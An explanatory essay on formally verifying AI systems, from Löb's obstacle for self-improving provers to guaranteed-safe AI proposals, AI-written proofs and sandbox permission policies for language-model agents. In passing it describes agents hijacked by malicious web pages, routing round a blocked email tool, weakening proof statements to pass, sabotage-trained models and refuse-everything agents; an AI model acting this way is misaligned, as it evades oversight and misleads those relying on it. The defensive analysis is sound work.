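A learning system changes its policy under a fixed update rule, but a more capable system might also rewrite the rule or design its own successor. Russell and colleagues list verifying such systems among their long-term research problems because of an obstacle in logic.

If the successor is a fixed network, its designer can try to verify it like any other. The obstacle appears when the successor also makes decisions by proof. Suppose a future corridor robot takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. The robot designs a replacement that works the same way but searches for proofs faster. It can't foresee every action the replacement will consider, so it needs the general statement that if T proves an action is safe, the action is safe.

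T can't prove that its safety proofs are always right, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If T could prove that its safety proofs are always right, and also that driving into the shut door is unsafe, it could prove that it never proves driving into the door is safe. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that driving into the door is safe, so T would have proved its own consistency. It could do that only if it were inconsistent, and then its proofs would be worthless.

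The robot could try to prove a separate statement for each action. Löb's theorem blocks this as well. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. The theorem follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the assumption "P is false" to T. The enlarged system can now prove that T doesn't prove P.
3. Adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction exactly when T proves P. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
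4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The enlarged system is inconsistent, so T proves P.

If P is "driving forward now is safe", the robot can justify relying on its replacement's proof of P only if it can prove P itself. The robot would then have to do all its replacement's work in advance, which removes the reason for building a replacement. Russell and colleagues wrote that it was not yet clear whether or how anyone could overcome this problem, or whether other verification methods of similar strength would have the same problem.

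One reply is to have each successor reason in a weaker formal system than its predecessor. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent, so a robot can approve such a replacement. But a chain of six systems allows only five generations of replacements, and each can prove less than the one before, which fits poorly with the aim of self-improvement.

Another approach is to replace proof with probability. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. In a precise sense, it comes to trust its own future probabilities without contradiction. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

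The most practical reply is to keep the proof checker fixed. The replacement may search for proofs by any method, but it can act only on those that the original checker accepts. The old robot then has to prove only that its replacement never bypasses the checker. This is an ordinary safety property of a program, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proving it. The robot still can't prove that the proofs the checker accepts are always right, so people have to vouch for that, as engineers already do for today's proof checkers. The checker then works like a shield, and the robot's successors can't replace it with a stronger checker unless people decide to trust that one too.

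## Whether general-purpose AI agents can be verified

The corridor robot can only move or wait, and its owners can list what might go wrong at the door. A general-purpose AI agent has far more options. It is usually a large language model (a neural network that produces text) connected to tools for browsing the web, running programs and sending messages. Some researchers want developers to prove such agents safe before anybody uses them.

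Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for verifying general-purpose AI agents in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). An agent cleverer than its makers may behave well in their tests and badly afterwards, but it can't do anything that a correct proof rules out, however clever it is. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, Russell, Seshia, Wing and others, turned the idea into a framework. Developers supply a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier proves that the agent meets the specification in that model, or at least proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

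The argument needs four premises:

- People can write down what the agent must and must not do.
- They have a model of the world that is accurate enough for the proof to apply.
- People or machines can find the proof.
- The proof covers the system that people actually use.

### Writing down the requirement

Russell and colleagues distinguish verification (whether engineers built the system right) from validity (whether they built the right system). In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container onto the floor, it will collect the same dirt repeatedly. With 20 g of dirt on the floor, a robot that never empties its container collects 20 g and stops, while one that dumps the dirt after each round collects a kilogram in 50 rounds. A verifier would correctly report that the second robot meets the requirement better.

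Russell and colleagues recommend requiring a clean floor instead, but that requirement is harder to write than it sounds. "The floor is clean again and again" (G F clean) still permits dumping, because the floor is clean at the end of every round. "From some point on, the floor stays clean" (F G clean) forbids endless dumping, but no robot can guarantee it while people walk in with muddy shoes. An engineer might settle for "the robot never empties its container onto the floor, and it removes new dirt within an hour", but a robot could meet that requirement by locking everybody out of the room.

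Each repair to the requirement closes a loophole that somebody has thought of. No proof can show that all the loopholes are closed because, as Russell and colleagues explain, nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

"Never harm anyone" raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define harm formally. Roughly, an action harms a person if it causes an outcome worse for them than some default. Suppose the corridor robot brings a patient's medicine in 40 steps, and a porter used to bring it in 20. The delay harms the patient if the default is the porter's service, but not if the default is no delivery. The definition is exact, but somebody has to supply the default, a scale for how good each outcome is, and a model of what causes what. For a general-purpose agent,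 they would have to supply these for every way the agent might affect anyone.

Language models can write specifications too, but not yet reliably. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which an AI tool had to translate a deliberately false claim into the proof language Lean. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

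Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the figures they cite come from other groups. In one study, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, and only 60.5% also had the right meaning. In another, leading models wrote specifications of real distributed systems that scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove.

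Advocates of guaranteed safety can reply that they don't need a definition of harm, since a proof that an agent keeps an electricity grid within its limits is valuable by itself. That is a good reply for an agent that runs a grid, but the more things an agent can do, the more such requirements it needs, and the less likely it is that somebody has thought of them all.

### An adequate model of the world

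In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs about software can be strong, but proofs about AI in the physical world will not be. The dangers that worry people most, such as a newly designed virus, depend on systems that nobody can model in enough detail for such proofs. Drug companies, for example, test the safety of a new medicine in clinical trials with volunteers rather than proving it harmless.

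Dickson adds two practical objections. The first is that even a perfect model needs accurate data about the present state of the world. The second is that checking a proof about the physical world takes more work than checking one about software. Anyone can download a proof about a program and recheck it, but if a proof assumes that a machine has a working lock, someone has to inspect the lock repeatedly.

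Omohundro, Nora Ammann and other defenders of the approach have replied that engineers don't need exact models. A bridge designer assumes a load heavier than any the bridge will carry and adds a safety margin, without predicting every lorry. Similarly, a world model can leave unknowns unspecified, cover only a limited domain, and come with monitors that switch control to a simpler backup when an assumption fails.

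The corridor example supports both sides. With the latch, engineers could prove that the robot never hits the door even if the people in the model can do anything. This works when a physical barrier stands between what people do and the harm. It doesn't work for the virus, because no virus is provably harmless if the model allows the human body to react in any way.

Much of what a language-model agent does is hard to verify because the effects depend on how people respond. When it gives advice, for example, any harm comes from what the reader does next. If the formal model allows readers to do anything, any sentence could lead to harm, and only an agent that stays silent can be proved safe. A model that predicts readers' reactions would require a theory of psychology that nobody has.

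Delgrange reaches a similar conclusion about agents that learn. Methods that verify during learning either require an accurate model of whatever affects safety, require fully known equations of motion, or don't scale to large problems. These assumptions fail in open-ended settings, where guarantees are "most needed".

Delgrange proposes that a language model write the missing world model as a program, which a model checker can then analyse. The agent acts, compares the results with the program and revises it. If a warehouse robot finds a corridor blocked, for instance, the language model rewrites the affected part of the specification and the program, and the verifier runs again. This could produce models much faster than human experts can, but the verifier only compares the program with the specification. Checking that the program matches the warehouse requires measurement. An agent that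 may rewrite its own specification could also end up with one that is easier to satisfy, so somebody else needs to approve the changes.

### Finding proofs at scale

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI itself to find the proofs, and later developments have supported that expectation. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) explains why language models suit the job. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. People only have to trust the checker, which is a small program.

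Less than a year later, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's model Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In the largest application to software so far, Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic published the work in October 2026 with Theorem, a verification firm, as *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

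The project avoided most of the work of writing requirements. These libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Each test names an entry point, the place where the input goes in, and a result that should never occur. The method turns such a test into a theorem:

1. Replace "for the inputs we tried" with "for every input under 64 MB".
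2. Compile the test and the library into machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor with a published formal description.
3. Let Claude write a proof that this machine code never crashes, misuses memory or fails one of its own internal checks.
4. Let the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker, accept or reject the proof.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could cover them all. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the no-crash proofs covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. People will not read these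 proofs and do not need to.

Attempting the proofs also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for them. Claude couldn't prove some programs, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those, as well as proofs for the programs that needed no changes.

The guarantee applies only to what the model covers, which is one single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET lists concurrency problems, libraries loaded while the program runs, and faulty hardware among the risks it leaves out. A library may also have bugs that can't be reached from any test's entry point.

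Other projects have verified single systems in more depth. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a small JavaScript engine, the kind of program that runs the scripts on web pages. It translates scripts into machine code as they run, and one missing check in that process can let an attacker corrupt the computer's memory. AI agents directed by one researcher wrote the engine and a proof that no input can crash it. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C, the proof has 485,000 lines of Lean, and the project took four weeks.

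For comparison, seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, has about 8,700 lines of C and took experts years to verify. Its proof establishes more: that the code behaves exactly as specified. Even so, the effort needed for proof has fallen so far that it is no longer the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software.

### Proofs about code and proofs about behaviour

The program that runs a language model is short and mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, so Claude could probably prove that it never crashes, for any prompt and any parameters. But this proof would not show that the model is safe. A helpful model and one trained to sabotage its users' work can differ only in their parameters, so a theorem that holds for any parameters holds for both.

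*SafeJIT* has the same limit. It proves that the engine runs every script without crashing, including a script that shows shoppers a false price.

To prove something about a neural network's behaviour, a verifier has to reason about its parameters. Ordinary programs are easier to reason about because a programmer wrote each loop for a reason, which a language model can often work out and state as an invariant. Parameters set by training have no such reasons behind them. Existing verifiers struggle with image networks of fewer than 80,000 parameters, and leading language models are vastly larger.

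Even a faster verifier would need a precise requirement to check. "Never crash" means the same thing for all 123 libraries, which is why the Anthropic project could grow so quickly. No comparable requirement exists for what a language model writes. A rule that the output never contains a particular word is easy to formalise but nearly useless. A more useful rule, that the output never helps anyone build a weapon, is hard to formalise because it depends on what the words mean and who reads them.

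Tegmark and Omohundro propose keeping the network out of the final product. A network would learn how to do a task, researchers would extract the method it had found and rewrite it as ordinary code, and AI would prove the code correct. In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues automated the extraction for small networks that had learned simple algorithms, such as adding binary numbers, and recovered a working program for 32 of 62 tasks. All of these tasks can be done by short programs, but there may be no short program for holding a conversation or running a business. An extracted program with billions of lines would be hardly easier to verify than the network.

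Some supporters of formal methods make a narrower claim. The essay *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls for verifying the software behind banking, energy and private messaging before AI-assisted attackers break it. It explicitly does not claim that formal methods solve AI safety in general.

### From the proof to the deployed system

Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* gives an example of a proof that covers only part of a product. The developers of HACL*, a cryptographic library, proved its code correct in the language F*, then translated it into C. Users found bugs more often in the small pieces of hand-written C around the verified code than in the verified code itself. Applying the proof to the compiled program also means relying on the translator, the C compiler and any unverified libraries.

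The theorems in *SafeJIT* and the Anthropic project are about the final machine code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They still rely on a model of the processor, which can also be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents verified xv6, a small operating system used mainly for teaching, down to the bytes of its compiled kernel. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V processor model that the proof relies on.

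Users of a language model that runs on a company's servers can't even tell which system they are dealing with. A service that relays their questions might substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the answers on the way. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic remedy. The provider first commits to a particular model without revealing it, then attaches to each response a proof that this model produced it. Users can check the proof without rerunning the model.

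If researchers ever proved something about a particular set of parameters, the certificate would let users confirm that those parameters had produced a given response. It would not show whether the response was true or harmless. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, stored notes and tools, so a proof that covered only the parameters would go out of date whenever somebody changed any of these.

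### Rice's theorem

Some critics argue that verifying advanced AI is impossible in principle. They often cite Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

No program can correctly tell, for every controller, whether the robot will hit the closed door in the corridor. For any program Q, we can write a controller that runs Q and then, if Q stops, drives the robot into the door. This robot hits the door if and only if Q stops, so a checker that was right about every controller could also tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

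Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know". Engineers can refuse to use any program that their checker can't prove. They will reject some harmless programs, as compilers do when they reject code that might mix up numbers and text, but every program they accept will have a proof. The theorem also doesn't prevent them from verifying particular programs, such as the original corridor controller, which needs only 80 checks.

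*SafeJIT* presents a proof about an engine that runs any JavaScript program, even though no checker can predict what every such program will do. The proof works because the engine's design limits what any script can do to the computer's memory.

This defence depends on designing a system with the proof in mind, and nobody designs a language model that way. Rice's theorem still isn't the obstacle, because a network of fixed size that produces one word from a prompt of limited length has finitely many possible inputs. A checker could in principle try them all, but there are far too many to do so in practice. Once the model can write and run its own programs, the theorem does apply to those programs, but engineers can run only the ones that come with a proof.

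### The complexity argument

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) presents a newer impossibility argument. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A record of a door opening and shutting a million times has low complexity, because a short program can print "open, shut" a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits.

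Let x describe one decision by an AI system, including its input, its output and the policy it must follow, and let P(x) mean that the decision complies. Hasan proves that for any sound formal system there is a number beyond which it can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) ∧ K(x) > n.

The proof uses a short program that searches through all valid proofs until it finds one of a statement of the form K(x) > n, then prints x. The program's length is a constant plus roughly the logarithm of n, which is much less than n when n is large. If the search succeeded, the program would be a description of x shorter than n, so K(x) > n would be false. A sound system therefore can't prove any such statement when n is large.

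Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a certain complexity. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x) to certify a decision. The difficulty comes from also requiring a proof that x is complex. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that formal systems can't prove high complexity, and this limit still applies when P(x) is added to the statement.

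Suppose people toss a coin a million times to decide whether the corridor door is open or closed, and a recorder logs the door's position and the robot's moves. The log is about as complex as a log of that length can be. A simple program can still read it line by line and confirm that the robot never drove at the closed door, without determining whether the log is random.

Hasan recommends instead that each decision carry its own proof of compliance, which a checker then verifies. This is a sensible design, but the impossibility claim would undermine it if it were true, because a decision that the formal system can't certify has no proof to carry. Under some policies, there are compliant decisions that can't be proved compliant. For example, Turing's result applies if the agent outputs a program and the policy requires that program to eventually stop. But complexity isn't the reason these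 proofs are missing, and the agent can choose a different program whose proof is easy.

### What engineers verify for language-model agents

Engineers currently get guarantees by verifying the system around the model. They can assume that the model may attempt any action and prove that the surrounding system keeps it within certain limits, without analysing the model's parameters. The table sorts typical requirements by the kinds of property introduced earlier.

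| What engineers check | Example | Kind of property |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent never writes to the customer database | Safety |
| Secrecy | Nothing the agent sends depends on the customer records | Hyperproperty |
| Order of tool calls | The agent never pays an invoice before a person approves it | Safety |
| Completion | Every customer request eventually gets an answer | Recurrence |
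| Generated code, results | The program never returns a wrong answer | Safety |
| Generated code, termination | The program always finishes | Guarantee |

**Permission policies** are the furthest developed. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, and a separate supervisor program checks its outgoing requests against a policy. For some types of traffic, the supervisor can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. It also keeps the real passwords outside the sandbox and inserts them only into requests that pass the checks.

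Policies with many rules can permit things that nobody intended. The developer zredlined (2026) therefore added a prover to OpenShell, which uses the constraint solver Z3 to check whether a policy lets data leave the sandbox or lets the agent write where it is only supposed to read. For example, an engineer might make a database read-only for one program and forget that another program in the sandbox can reach it too. The solver looks for any combination of permissions that would allow such a leak or write, rather than trying requests one by one. If no such combination exists, the solver can prove that the policy allows neither.

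Such a proof holds whatever the model does, as with a shield around a learning robot, so it remains valid if the model is replaced or a malicious web page hijacks the agent. But the policy may change. NVIDIA describes agents that, when they run into a restriction, propose a policy update for a person to approve or reject. The prover can check each proposal before the person decides.

A permission policy doesn't cover what the agent does with its permissions. An agent that may email customers can send them false information. It can also leak a secret it is allowed to know, for example by choosing one greeting for customers in debt and another for the rest. The absence of such leaks is a hyperproperty, because checking it requires comparing runs with different customer records. The xv6 project hasn't proved the corresponding property for its operating system, which is that one process can't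 learn another's data, even though an operating system is far more orderly than a language model.

**Rules on the order of tool calls** can, for example, forbid an agent from contacting anyone outside the company once it has opened a confidential file. In temporal logic, this rule is G (opened → G ¬sent). It is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by recording only whether the agent has opened such a file and blocking any later outside messages.

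*AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, introduced a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In their tests with agents that write code, the rules prevented unsafe runs in more than 90% of cases. But a monitor that applies every rule correctly can still let through an unsafe action that no rule describes.

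Rules about tools also fail if the agent has another way to do the same thing. An agent that can't use the email tool might write a program that opens its own network connection. Engineers therefore need a permission policy beneath these rules, so that the agent can reach anything outside the sandbox only through the monitor.

Such monitors can't enforce the rule "every request eventually gets an answer", even if a deadline is added. Blocking actions doesn't produce an answer, and no verified backup can write one in the model's place. The owner can only pass late requests to a person. An agent that refuses every task meets all the permission and ordering rules, like the robot that never leaves cell 1.

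**Generated code** allows the strongest guarantees about what an agent produces, because a program can come with a proof, but the proof covers only the properties it states. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove memory safety and partial correctness for parts of a compression library. Partial correctness means that any result the code returns is right, but it doesn't rule out the code running forever. The xv6 proofs likewise don't show that every process keeps making progress.

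Agents worked on one function of that library in 1,595 sessions, but people kept control of the models and specifications. This addresses Tolmach and Klaus's worry about agents weakening the statement being proved to make the proof succeed.

People can also test a specification before relying on it. In Anthropic's October project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python. To check this description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both it and the standard version of Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 others were known edge cases. A specification of good behaviour for a general-purpose agent can't be tested this way, because there is no standard version of good behaviour to compare it with.

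### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to build guaranteed-safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Under the original plan, AI systems would help specialists write a mathematical model of one domain, such as an electricity grid, and the requirements for it. A "gatekeeper" would then let an AI agent act in that domain only if there was a proof that the risk would stay below an agreed limit. Confining each guarantee to one domain partly addresses Dickson's objections.

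In late 2025 ARIA dropped an £18 million award for a new organisation that was to develop the programme's own machine learning, because commercial models were improving so quickly at the same tasks. It put more emphasis on tools that people and AI systems can use to write and check models, specifications and proofs. Both the original and revised plans aim for proofs about what an AI system proposes to do in a particular domain, and neither requires a proof about the general-purpose model that helps produce those proofs.
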